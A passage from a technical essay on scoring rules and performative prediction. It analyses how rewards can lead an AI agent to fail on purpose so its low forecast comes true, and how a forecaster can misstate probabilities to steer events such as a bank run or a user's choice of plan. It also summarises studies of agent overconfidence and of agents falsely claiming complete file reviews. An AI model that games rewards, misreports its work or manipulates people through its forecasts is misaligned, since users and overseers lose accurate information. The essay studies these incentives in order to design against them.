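more than failure. With w = 1 and ten forecasts of 40%, the total is 1 − 2 = −1. The agent earns a full point more by failing, although the weight of 1 would have been safe for a single forecast. If the agent states the same confidence throughout, failing pays below 45% with ten steps and below about 48% with thirty, so the single success reward hardly matters.

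The limit on w becomes 1/T. A developer can meet it by averaging the confidence scores instead of adding them, or by rewarding success at every step as well. The developer could also train the actions on success and use the scoring rule to train only the stated numbers, or score the forecast against separate attempts at the task.

### Training an agent to predict its own failure

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained agents to state the probability that their whole attempt at a task would succeed. At each step, the agent wrote one action and then gave this probability as a confidence from 0 to 100. The main model, Qwen2.5-7B, worked in three text-based environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), TextWorld (adventure games) and WebShop (simulated shopping).

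In the offline experiments, the model learned from recordings of its untrained version. Hathidara cut each recording into steps and labelled every step with the recording's final outcome. The model proposed an action and a confidence, but the action was never carried out, so it could not change the label. McCarthy's assumption therefore held, and the reward gave the model no incentive to fail.

Confidence became much better at separating steps from successful and failed attempts. In every environment, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence came from successful attempts about 4.3 times as often as the average step, up from 1.1 to 1.6 times before training. However, failed attempts tend to last longer, so the step number alone gives away a good deal. These are the AUROC figures:

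| Environment | Confidence before training | Confidence after training | After training, adjusted for step number and output length | Step number and output length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

On ALFWorld and TextWorld, a formula using only the step number and output length did better than the trained confidence. The adjusted figures still show that training added some information of its own, since the untrained confidence was close to 0.5 after the same adjustment.

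Hathidara also compared six ways of rewarding confidence on WebShop and found no statistically significant difference between them, with AUROCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.88. One of the six was the improper linear score, but AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so this result does not show that an improper rule produces honest forecasts.

### How the online reward was weighted

In the online experiments, the agent chose its own actions, so it did control the outcome. It made six attempts at each task, and training reinforced the steps that received more credit than the group average. Each step's credit was the sum of 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, the Brier reward 1 − (c − y)² for the confidence stated at that step, and small terms for format and for spreading out the confidences.

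Success and the Brier reward each have a weight of 1 and count at every step. For a step with confidence c, success therefore adds 1 + (2c − 1) = 2c to the credit, which is never negative. So the reward avoids the mistake of counting success only once. It also leaves out most of the incentive described at the start of this section. The agent writes its action just before the confidence that is scored with it, and the credit for an action does not include the scores of earlier forecasts, so training never rewards an action for making an earlier forecast come true.

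The term for spreading out the confidences has a different effect. In the arm that Hathidara calls Brier+φ, it adds 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which is largest at 50% and is meant to keep confidences away from 0 and 100%. Leaving out the parts that do not depend on c, the expected reward is

−(c − p)² + 0.4c(1 − c).

Its slope is −2(c − p) + 0.4 − 0.8c, which is zero at

c = (p + 0.2)/1.4.

An agent certain to fail maximizes its reward by reporting 14%, and one certain to succeed does so by reporting 86%. The best report equals the true probability only at 50%, so this reward is not strictly proper.

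The other arms also distort confidence. Two of them replace this term with one that rewards distance from the group's average confidence. When this new term is combined with an ordinary Brier score and the group average is 20%, an agent with a 30% chance of success scores best by reporting about 37%. Two arms also give successes and failures equal total weight within each group of attempts. If the true probability equals the group's success rate, that weighting makes 50% the best report, whatever the rate is. No online arm used the Brier score without an extra term.

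### What changed on ALFWorld

Hathidara compared four confidence rewards with the untrained agent and with a control that was trained on success and format but not on confidence:

| Agent | Task success | Mean confidence | Calibration error | AUROC, first three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.1% | 47.5% | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Success and format only | 18.8% | 47.4% | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Brier + spread | 19.4% | 16.1% | 0.12 | 0.76 |
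| Balanced Brier + spread | 19.7% | 16.3% | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Brier + dispersion | 18.9% | 8.5% | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Balanced Brier + dispersion | 20.3% | 8.2% | 0.05 | 0.74 |

Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 under every confidence reward, and task success barely changed. Confidence also became more useful for choosing which attempts to continue. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that came from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

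Hathidara cautions that much of the improvement in calibration comes from learning the base rate. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but only about 5% of steps belonged to a successful attempt, because failed attempts ran longer. An agent could get a calibration error near zero by forecasting about 5% at every step. The share of steps that belonged to a successful attempt varied between 4.6% and 5.7% across the agents, so a constant forecast at the right rate would have a Brier score between −0.044 and −0.054. The four trained agents scored in the same range, so their Brier scores over all steps were about the same as a constant forecast's.

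The first three steps give better evidence of discrimination. The success rate in those steps was 19% to 20%, so a constant forecast of that rate would score between −0.15 and −0.16. Three of the four trained agents scored about −0.14.

The spread term may account for part of the remaining calibration error. An agent that followed the formula above and succeeded 5% of the time would forecast about 18%, and the two agents trained with the term forecast 16% on average. Their calibration error was about twice that of the two agents trained without it. But in the first three steps, the agents trained with the term had the lower error, so the term does not explain the whole difference.

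On ALFWorld, the agents learned which tasks they would probably fail. Before training, in one test with sampling randomness turned off, the agent's confidence was 50% at the first step of every task. After training, its first-step confidence separated easier tasks from harder ones, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70. Hathidara's pre-chosen measure was how well the agent distinguished good attempts from bad ones at the same task, and this did not detectably improve. It did improve in the early steps on TextWorld, where task success also rose from 14.6% to 26.2%, but a control experiment could not show whether the confidence reward was responsible.

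The 2c calculation predicts the steady success rate on ALFWorld, since none of the rewards tested made failing better for the agent than succeeding. For that reason, the result is weak evidence that scoring an agent's forecasts is safe in general. Each reward also had only one training run. The control's success rate did not improve either, even though success was its main reward, so this amount of training may have been too small to change the rate much in either direction.

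Calibration training also brings agents into the range where the weights matter most. Under the Brier score alone, failure scores better than success when confidence is below 50%. The untrained agent's mean confidence was just under that, at 47.5%, and after training it was between 8% and 16%. At 16%, with a Brier score at each of ten steps and a single reward for success, failing would earn 5.8 points more than succeeding.

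### Overconfidence when no score is at stake

Agents without this kind of training usually err in the opposite direction. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three frontier models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems that usually require changes to several files. One agent attempted each task, and a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work, partway through, or after reading the finished code.

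| Model | Actual success | Estimate at 25% of the work | At 50% | At 75% | After the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Gemini's estimates before the work began averaged 99%. Confidence fell during the work, and Claude's ended up below its actual success rate. But the drops were similar in successful and failed attempts, so they were little use as a warning. For all three models, estimates made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made after seeing the finished code, though the differences were within the margin of error.

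When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The instruction lowered GPT's estimates by about the same amount for good and bad code. Rescaling GPT's original estimates instead reduced the error to 0.01.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) asked three models to forecast their own chance of success on command-line tasks before taking any action. The models saw only the task description, and all three were overconfident on both benchmarks. On OpenThoughts-TBLite, the average forecast exceeded the actual success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points.

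On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of −0.21 and the two smaller models scored between −0.30 and −0.40. Always forecasting 50% would have scored −0.25.

A more capable agent can be less likely to report failure. *CURA* (2026) compared two agents on 361 computer-use tasks. The stronger one solved 290 and was right 80.7% of the time when it said it had finished. The weaker one solved 113 and was right only 44.9% of the time when it said so. But the weaker agent declared failure 142 times, while the stronger one never did.

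### Error or strategy

These gaps do not show that the agents misreport strategically. Kaddour et al. and Suvarna et al. asked for estimates without attaching a reward to them, so the agents gained nothing by giving a false number. Under a Brier score, an agent that says 77% and succeeds 22% of the time would lose an average of 0.30 points per task compared with saying 22%. The incentive derived above also leads agents to forecast low and then fail, whereas these agents forecast high and then failed. Their earlier training may have rewarded confident reports, but this data would look the same whether the agents had learned that habit or were sincerely mistaken.

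Some false reports are harder to explain as poor forecasting. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had twelve models review sets of files and compared their final reports with records of what they had done. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not read every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The information needed for a correct report was in the agent's own record. But the test is designed not to infer intent, and an agent that loses track of its work could make the same false claim as one that hides the gap.

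To show that an agent misreports its confidence, we need some evidence of what it believes. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, trained simple classifiers to predict success from the internal activity of three coding models. In all nine combinations of model and task type, one of these classifiers beat the methods that used only the probabilities of the agent's output text. For the largest model on database queries, the best classifier had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for the simplest of those methods. However, Mammen and colleagues did not compare the classifiers with confidence the agents stated in words. A classifier can also pick up information that the model does not use when it states its confidence.

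As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether agents fail on purpose to match an earlier forecast. The nearest evidence comes from Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues, who studied single answers and found that training on a scoring rule alone drove accuracy to about zero. Their results show that a model can learn to fail for reward when it chooses its answer and its confidence together, but not that an agent would abandon a task halfway because it had given a low forecast an hour earlier.

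Calibration statistics would not reveal such behaviour, because an agent that says 10% and then makes sure it fails looks only slightly overconfident and gets a Brier score of −0.01. A test would have to compare success rates instead. Researchers could assign the opening forecast at random, say 10% or 40%, and train the agent with a reward that credits its later actions for the score on that forecast. A low forecast might discourage an agent even without a reward for failing, so they would need to repeat the test with different weights on the Brier score. If the reward is the cause, success after a 10% forecast should fall when the Brier score counts double and recover when it counts once, while success after a 40% forecast should not fall in either case.

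## A published forecast of a bank run

A forecaster that takes no other action can still influence an event if people read the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which many depositors withdraw their money at once. Banks lend out most of what depositors pay in, so they can't repay everyone at the same time. Readers who see a high probability therefore have a reason to withdraw early, and their withdrawals make a run more likely.

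Let the reaction function f(c) be the probability of the event once the forecaster has published c. If f(0.3) = 0.5, publishing 30% makes the true probability 50%, so 30% is not an honest report. An honest report has to be a fixed point, where c = f(c), so that the forecast is still correct after people have read it and reacted. The fixed points are where the graph of f meets the diagonal. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows f and that whoever pays for the forecast does not.

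### When an honest forecast exists

In the 1950s, economists debated whether a public prediction about society could be correct, since people who hear it may change their behaviour. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) argued that it could, and Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion about election polls that year. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains that both proofs rest on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. A correct public prediction exists if the quantities involved are bounded and people's reactions are continuous, meaning a tiny change in the prediction never makes the outcome jump.

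For a single probability, the proof is short. Since f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1, the graph of f starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the graph has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal at least once. If its slope also stays between −1 and 1 and never gets arbitrarily close to either, it meets the diagonal only once.

The forecaster may still be unable to find this number because, as Palacio-Vera points out, it has to know how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, continued Grunberg and Modigliani's work with a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

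Boeken and colleagues give a simple case with no honest report. A forecast of rising Covid-19 cases leads policymakers to impose social distancing, which prevents the rise. In their simplified version, policymakers act whenever the published probability of many cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. So f(c) is 1 for forecasts up to 50% and 0 for higher ones. The graph jumps across the diagonal without touching it, so every possible forecast is wrong.

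Of these wrong forecasts, 50% gets the best Brier score, −0.25, but it guarantees many cases. Publishing 51% would prevent the outbreak and score −0.26. So a forecaster who cares only about the score would publish 50%, the highest number that does not trigger action, even though the difference is only 0.01 points.

An honest report is possible again if the response to the forecast is gradual. Suppose the chance of distancing rises steadily from 0 to 100% as the forecast rises from 40% to 60%. Then f(0.5) = 0.5, and the forecaster can honestly publish 50%. Boeken and colleagues instead propose forecasting the number of cases separately with and without distancing.

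### The best report under the Brier score

When the forecaster publishes c, its expected Brier score is

−(c − f(c))² − f(c)(1 − f(c)).

This is the earlier formula with f(c) in place of p, so the predictability term now depends on the report. A report is performatively optimal if it has the highest expected score, counting the forecast's influence on the event.

To find it, write α for the slope of f at c. The slope of the expected score is −2(c − f(c)) + α(2c − 1). At the best report this is zero, unless the best report is 0 or 1, so

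c − f(c) = α(c − ½).

The left side is the amount by which the forecaster overstates the probability. It is zero only if α = 0, meaning a small change in the forecast has no effect, or if c is exactly 50%, as in the gradual version of the Covid example.

Take a linear reaction with a slope of 0.2 and a fixed point at 0.7:

f(c) = 0.7 + 0.2(c − 0.7) = 0.56 + 0.2c.

The condition becomes 0.8c − 0.56 = 0.2c − 0.1, which gives c = 0.46/0.6, or about 77%. The true probability is then about 71%, so the forecaster overstates it by about 5 percentage points. The forecaster scores −0.2073 on average, compared with −0.21 for honestly publishing 70%.

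The honest forecast of 70% scores worse than a slightly higher one because the penalty for a small error is tiny. Publishing 71% instead raises the true probability to 70.2%, which leaves an error of 0.8 points. The squared error adds 0.00006 to the expected penalty, but the more predictable outcome reduces it by 0.0008. As the forecast rises further, the penalty for error grows faster than the benefit of predictability, and the expected score is best at 77%.

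Here are the best reports for other slopes, with the fixed point always at 70%. An honest forecast scores −0.21 in every row.

| Slope α | Best report | True probability | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 65.6% | 71.8% | −0.206 |
| −0.2 | 67.1% | 70.6% | −0.209 |
| 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% | −0.210 |
| 0.2 | 76.7% | 71.3% | −0.207 |
| 0.3 | 85.0% | 74.5% | −0.201 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 82.0% | −0.180 |
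| 0.6 | 100% | 88.0% | −0.120 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 94.0% | −0.060 |

At a slope of 0.4, the best report is already certainty. At steeper slopes, the error shrinks again because the true probability follows the forecast more closely, but the forecaster's influence on the event keeps growing.

### When a high forecast makes the event less likely

A negative α means people react against the forecast. Palacio-Vera divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. His example for trackers is a bank run, and his example for hermits is a traffic jam, where drivers avoid a road they expect to be busy.

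With a slope of −0.2, the forecaster publishes 67% when the true probability is 71%. It understates the probability because a lower forecast makes the event more likely. The sign of the slope therefore determines the direction of the error, but the true probability moves away from 50% with either sign. With a fixed point of 30% instead of 70%, the error changes direction and the true probability falls below 30%.

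Sometimes even the sign of α is uncertain. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues describe two reactions to opinion polls. In the bandwagon effect voters move towards the leading party, and in the underdog effect they move towards a trailing one. For a forecast that the leader will win, α is positive if the bandwagon effect is stronger and negative if the underdog effect is. Published findings on the strength of both effects conflict.

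### The bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues use this reaction function for their bank:

f(c) = c − 1.5(c − 0.1)(c − 0.6)(c − 0.9).

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points, and the newspaper can honestly publish any of the three. A forecast of 30% calms depositors a little and makes the true probability 24.6%, while a forecast of 80% alarms them and makes it 82.1%.

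Now suppose that the newspaper announces a certain run. The product is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.036, and 1.5 times that is 0.054, so

f(1) = 1 − 0.054 = 0.946.

A forecast of 100% scores 0 if the run happens and −1 if it does not, which gives an average of −0.054. Oesterheld and colleagues state the function and its fixed points, and the scores here follow from their function by direct calculation:

| Published forecast | True probability of a run | Average Brier score |
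|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | −0.081 |
| 3% | 8.2% | −0.078 |
| 10% (honest) | 10% | −0.090 |
| 60% (honest) | 60% | −0.240 |
| 90% (honest) | 90% | −0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | −0.054 |

The forecaster scores best by reporting that a run is certain. The best low forecast, about 3%, would have left the risk of a run at about 8%. By publishing 100% instead, the forecaster gains 0.024 points and very probably brings down the bank. Under the log score, where the penalty for mistaken certainty has no limit, the best report is about 97%, which makes the true probability about 94%.

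A small bonus would change this choice. If the newspaper added 0.03 points to the score whenever there was no run, a forecast of about 3% would score best. The bonus works like the correctness reward in the earlier sections, and it requires the newspaper to decide in advance which outcome it wants. That is easy for a bank run, but a newspaper should not want its election forecasts to favour a candidate. The 3% forecast would still be dishonest, since the true risk is more than twice the published figure.

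Oesterheld and colleagues chose this function to illustrate several fixed points and did not estimate it from depositors' behaviour, so we can't infer anything about real banks from the size of the effect.

### Whether another scoring rule would help

Under any strictly proper rule, the expected score for publishing c is G(c) + G′(c)(f(c) − c), where G is again the strictly convex function that gives an honest forecaster's expected score. Setting the slope of this to zero gives the condition for any smooth rule:

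c − f(c) = α G′(c)/G″(c),

where G″ is the slope of G′. For the Brier score, the ratio G′/G″ is c − ½, which gives the earlier condition.

A strictly convex function is flat at one point at most, so a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can be the best report only if it falls at that point or if α is zero there. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if we draw a reaction function at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that any such fixed point is the best report is zero. They also show that for every strictly proper rule and every fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function with no other fixed point under which misreporting still scores better.

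The condition also limits the error. If L is the steepest slope f can have in either direction, the error is at most L times the largest absolute value of G′/G″, which is ½ for the Brier score and about 0.22 for the log score. With L = 0.2, the forecast can be off by up to 10 percentage points under the Brier score and about 4.5 under the log score. The Brier limit is reached when f has a slope of 0.2 and a fixed point of 87.5%, since the forecaster then publishes 100% and the true probability is 90%.

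If L is below 1, the forecast also can't be further from the fixed point than the largest error divided by 1 − L. For the Brier score with L = 0.2, that is 12.5 points, which the same example reaches. As L approaches 1, this second limit grows too large to be useful. Oesterheld and colleagues show this with a function in which the true probability rises by 0.97 points for each point the forecast rises, until both reach 80%, the only fixed point. Above that, the true probability stays at 80%. An honest forecast of 80% scores −0.16. Publishing 0% makes the true probability 2.4% and scores −0.024, which is better. That forecast is off by only 2.4 points, but it lowers the true probability by almost 78 points compared with the honest one, so a small error doesn't show that the forecaster had little influence.

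### Smaller errors at uneven stakes

For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that make the error as small as the developer wants. They use an exponential function, which for a single probability is

G(c) = e^(Kc)/K.

Its ratio G′/G″ is 1/K at every c, so the error is at most L/K. A developer who knows an upper bound on L can make the error as small as they want by choosing a large enough K.

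The drawback is that the cost of a misreport depends heavily on the probability. Under the Brier score, an error of 5 points costs 0.0025 whether the true probability is 50% or 67%. Under the exponential rule, the cost of the same error is proportional to e^(Kp). Here is how uneven the stakes become when L is 0.5, a case in which the Brier score allows errors of up to 25 points:

| Largest error allowed | K | Cost of a misreport at p = 2/3, relative to p = 1/2 |
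|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10 | 5 times |
| 2 points | 25 | 65 times |
| 1 point | 50 | about 4,200 times |
| 0.5 points | 100 | about 17 million times |

Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a model trained with such a rule might be much worse at forecasting probabilities near one half than near two thirds. A human forecaster would need stakes of millions of dollars for some questions and a few cents for others. They also prove that under any rule that guarantees small errors for all reaction functions with a given L, the stakes vary by a factor that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. This holds even for probabilities between 25% and 75%.

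Uneven stakes are not enough when there are three or more outcomes, as when the newspaper forecasts whether the bank will fail, be rescued or carry on as usual. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any given L, there is a limit below which no proper scoring rule can keep the best report's error for every reaction function.

The proof can be pictured on a map where a forecast with three probabilities is a point in a triangle and G is the height of the ground at that point. An honest forecaster's expected score is the same everywhere along a contour line. If readers react to any movement along a contour by shifting the true probabilities uphill, a forecaster can gain by misreporting sideways, along the contour. The ground slopes in nearly the same direction at neighbouring points on the contour, so a small misreport lowers the expected score only slightly, while the uphill shift raises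 it by more. With two outcomes, the forecast can only move along a line, so there is no sideways direction.

The proof shows that a small error is unavoidable. When L is small, this error is about 0.013 times L, measured as the straight-line distance between the published and true lists of probabilities. The theorem therefore rules out arbitrarily small errors, but it doesn't establish how small the best rule's error could be.

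### Simulated reactions

To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasters who maximise the Brier score. For two outcomes, they tried linear reactions with slopes from 0 to 1 and fixed points at every probability. The largest errors matched the theoretical limit for slopes up to 0.5 and fell for steeper slopes, as the table shows for the 70% fixed point.

They then simulated forecasts with five outcomes. For each run, they drew five random lists of probabilities, one list for each outcome. If the forecaster published certainty in one outcome, that outcome's list became the true probabilities. If the forecast was less certain, the true probabilities were an average of the five lists, weighted by the published probabilities. Of 1,000 runs, 52 failed to finish within two minutes, which left 948.

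| Distance | Average | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the best report to the true probabilities | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| From the best report to the fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

These are straight-line distances between lists of probabilities. For example, a distance of 0.1 corresponds to overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by 7.

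Errors tended to be larger when the forecast had more influence (a correlation of 0.31) and when the fixed point was further from equal probabilities for all five outcomes (0.41). Actual errors were on average 0.40 below the theoretical limit, which was much too high here.

The averages depend on how the researchers generated the reactions. In these simulations, switching the forecast from certainty in one outcome to certainty in another replaces the true probabilities with unrelated random ones. Few published forecasts affect outcomes that much. If changing a forecast moves the true probability by only a hundredth as much, the Brier limit for two outcomes is half a percentage point.

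### Auditing the forecaster

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes audits as a remedy. If a financial institution misreports an important economic figure, investigators can demand its documents and punish it. In Chan's model, the expected punishment grows with the square of the gap between the published number and p, here the probability before anyone published a forecast.

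Suppose that publishing c moves the probability from p towards c by a share α of the gap, so that p is the fixed point. If the expected punishment is (A/2)(c − p)² and A is large enough for the formula to give a maximum, the best report under the Brier score is

c = p + α(2p − 1)/(A + 2 − 4α),

or 0 or 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range. With p = 0.7 and α = 0.2, this gives 76.7% without audits, 72.5% with A = 2, and 70.7% with A = 10. Heavier punishment brings the forecast closer to 70% but never all the way. The expected punishment for a very small misreport is almost zero, just like the penalty for inaccuracy, so some misreporting always pays. Chan proves that this holds for every strictly proper scoring rule.

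Chan's solution is to drop the scoring rule and pay the forecaster a fixed amount, minus any punishment. The forecaster then gains nothing from a more predictable outcome, and its best report is exactly p.

However, p is not always an honest report in the sense used here. Chan also considers elections in which a very confident forecast makes the result closer because supporters of the likely winner stay at home. In that model, if a candidate's chance of winning is 70% before the forecast, publishing 70% lowers it to 66.8%. A forecast of about 67.5% would still be correct after publication. Fixed pay with audits would reward the forecaster for publishing 70%, even though the forecaster knows this number will be wrong once people have read it.

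The audit also works only if the auditor can tell how far a forecast is from p. Chan acknowledges that an inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible as the true probability, and that it is unclear how an audit would penalize an algorithm. A developer can easily subtract points from a model's reward, but knowing when to do so is harder, because an auditor who could work out p for every question would not need the forecaster.

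### Accurate forecasts that are still unwelcome

Suppose a developer found a way to make the forecaster publish only fixed points. In the bank example, it could choose between 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the Brier score, 60% has an expected score of −0.24 and the other two have −0.09 each, so the rule rewards the forecaster equally for a bank that is probably safe and one that is probably doomed. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with two outcomes, the fixed point with the highest expected score is always either the lowest or the highest. This holds for every strictly proper rule because G is convex.

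The exponential rule breaks the tie in favor of a run, which is worrying. Its G rises with the probability of a run, so higher fixed points always score better. With K = 50, the forecaster publishes about 93% and the true probability is about 92%. This forecast is almost honest, yet it causes a run that a different honest forecast would probably have prevented. A mirror-image rule with e^(K(1 − c)) leads to a forecast of about 9%, with a true probability just under 10%. A developer who knows which outcome is better could choose the rule accordingly, but the forecaster would still be influencing whether a run happens.

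Private beliefs can also affect their own truth. Konek and Levinstein's *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* describes a school of philosophy that treats accuracy as the fundamental aim of belief and derives the rules of rational belief from it. Hilary Greaves challenged this approach in 2013 with cases in which the truth depends on what a person believes. Suppose someone's chance of jumping across a stream equals their confidence of success. Here f(c) = c, so every level of confidence matches the actual chance. Yet the Brier score is −0.25 for 50% confidence and 0, the best possible score, for certainty of either success or failure. If accuracy were all that mattered, being sure of falling in would be as good as being sure of getting across, and better than being unsure.

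In some of Greaves's cases, a person knowingly adopts a false belief because it makes their other beliefs more accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues note that these cases need beliefs about several propositions, whereas a forecaster whose forecast is published can score better by being dishonest about a single event.

Oesterheld and colleagues prefer methods that lead to a fixed point without choosing it for its score, such as training that holds the outcome's probability constant while the forecast adjusts to it. Fixed points are also called performatively stable because each one scores best against the outcomes it produces. The fixed point such a method reaches depends on where it starts, so it could still settle on 90% for the bank. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that if a model reliably reports fixed points, people could try to use it only for questions with a single, desirable fixed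 point.

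## Advice that decides which action is taken

A conditional forecast, which gives one probability for each action, can be correct in the Covid example, where no single forecast could be. The forecaster can predict many cases without distancing and few with it. Policymakers then impose distancing, and both predictions are correct. Boeken and colleagues also mention the UN climate panel, which forecasts global temperatures separately for several air-pollution scenarios.

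### When fixing the action is enough

Conditional forecasts remove the problem if the forecast affects the outcome only by changing which action people take. The outcome then has a single true probability given each action, whatever the forecaster reports.

Boeken and colleagues state this condition in their first theorem using a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A correct conditional forecast always exists if every path from the forecast to the outcome passes through the action. If some path bypasses the action, people's reactions can make every forecast wrong, though this doesn't always happen. They also assume that no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome. This assumption fails if, for example, managers give risky plans only to their best teams, because the success rate of those plans then partly reflects how good the teams are.

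A forecast can easily affect the outcome without changing which action is taken. A team that hears its plan has a 40% chance of success may work less hard on it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes a professor who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant without specifying a dish. A forecast that the professor won't enjoy the meal could lead the professor to order a cheaper dish, even after the restaurant has been chosen. Describing the actions in more detail reduces this kind of influence.

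### Understating the better plan

Even when the condition holds, a proper scoring rule can reward bad advice, as Othman and Sandholm showed in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). In Boeken and colleagues' version of their example, plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has a 25% chance. The user picks the plan with the higher forecast, and the forecaster gets a Brier score for that plan only, since nobody sees how the other one would have turned out.

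| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Plan chosen | User's chance of success | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 25% (honest) | A | 50% | −0.25 |
| 20% | 25% (honest) | B | 25% | −0.19 |
| 50% (honest) | 51% | B | 25% | −0.26 |

The forecaster gains 0.06 points by understating plan A, which halves the user's chance of success. It loses no points for this false forecast because nobody tries plan A. Overstating plan B also leads the user to the worse plan, but the forecaster loses points because the user then tests the false forecast.

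A calibration check would not reveal the lie. If the forecaster gave the same advice in a thousand similar cases, users would try plan B each time and succeed in about 250, as forecast. The forecaster would also have a better average Brier score than an honest one. Users would discover the problem only if some of them tried plan A and found that it works half the time instead of one time in five.

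The incentive comes from the predictability term, −p(1 − p). Let plan A be the better plan. An honest forecast of plan B scores higher than an honest forecast of plan A when

p_A(1 − p_A) > p_B(1 − p_B),

which rearranges to

(p_A − p_B)(1 − p_A − p_B) > 0.

Since p_A is larger than p_B, this is true exactly when the two probabilities add up to less than 100%. With plans at 90% and 70%, the forecaster scores best by recommending the 90% plan. With plans at 80% and 10%, it scores −0.16 for honest advice and −0.09 for steering the user to the 10% plan. The conflict is therefore most likely on hard problems, where few plans have a good chance of working.

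The incentive can be stronger when there are more than two outcomes. In *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the best action, which makes every outcome equally likely, with an action that is certain to lead to one particular bad outcome. With ten possible outcomes and a version of the Brier score that gives a perfect forecast 1, the forecaster scores 0.1 for recommending the best action and 1 for the bad one.

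Paying only for improvements on an earlier forecast does not solve the problem either. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager choosing between two developers. Current forecasts give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes that A's chance is 70% and that B's forecast is right. If the expert reports this honestly, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because B's forecast needed no correction. If the expert corrects A's forecast but lowers B's below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert earns 0.01 Brier points on average for the correction.

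### What the impossibility results cover

Othman and Sandholm also proved that this problem extends beyond the Brier score. As Hudson states it, their result assumes a single forecaster, a user who always picks the option with the best forecast, and a scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike. Under these assumptions, any rule that strictly rewards honesty about the best action gives the forecaster a reason to lie about the others.

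If a strictly proper rule for two outcomes treats success and failure alike, G is symmetric around 50%. Since G is also strictly convex, it is lowest there. An honest forecaster therefore expects a better score on a plan with a 25% chance of success than on one with a 50% chance.

Boeken and colleagues' second theorem drops the assumption that the user picks the best-looking option. It applies to rules that score only the forecast for the chosen action, and it assumes that forecasts affect outcomes only through that choice. The rule must also allow a slightly wrong forecast of a predictable outcome to score better than an honest forecast of an unpredictable one, as the Brier and log scores do. Under any such rule, with some users, the forecaster does best by misstating even its forecast for the chosen action.

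Suppose a user keeps plan A, which has a 50% chance of success, unless the forecast for plan B is at least 95%. Plan B's true chance is 90%. An honest forecaster scores −0.25 because the user stays with A. A forecaster who states 95% for B gets the user to switch and scores −0.0925 on average. A calibration check could find this error, given enough cases.

The theorem covers users who give every action some chance, as well as users whose choice is completely determined by the forecasts, so adding randomness is not enough to guarantee that honest advice scores best. If the user in Othman and Sandholm's example took the worse-looking plan 10% of the time, honest advice would score −0.244 on average. Stating 20% for plan A would still score better, at −0.203.

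### Choosing partly at random

When the user chooses at random, Chen and colleagues divide each score by the probability of the action taken. If the user takes an action one time in ten, the score for that action's forecast is multiplied by ten. The expected total is then the sum of the ordinary expected scores for all the actions, as if the user had tried every one. In the example, honest advice scores −0.25 − 0.1875 = −0.4375, and stating 20% for plan A scores −0.5275. These totals do not depend on how likely the user is to take each plan, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the choice.

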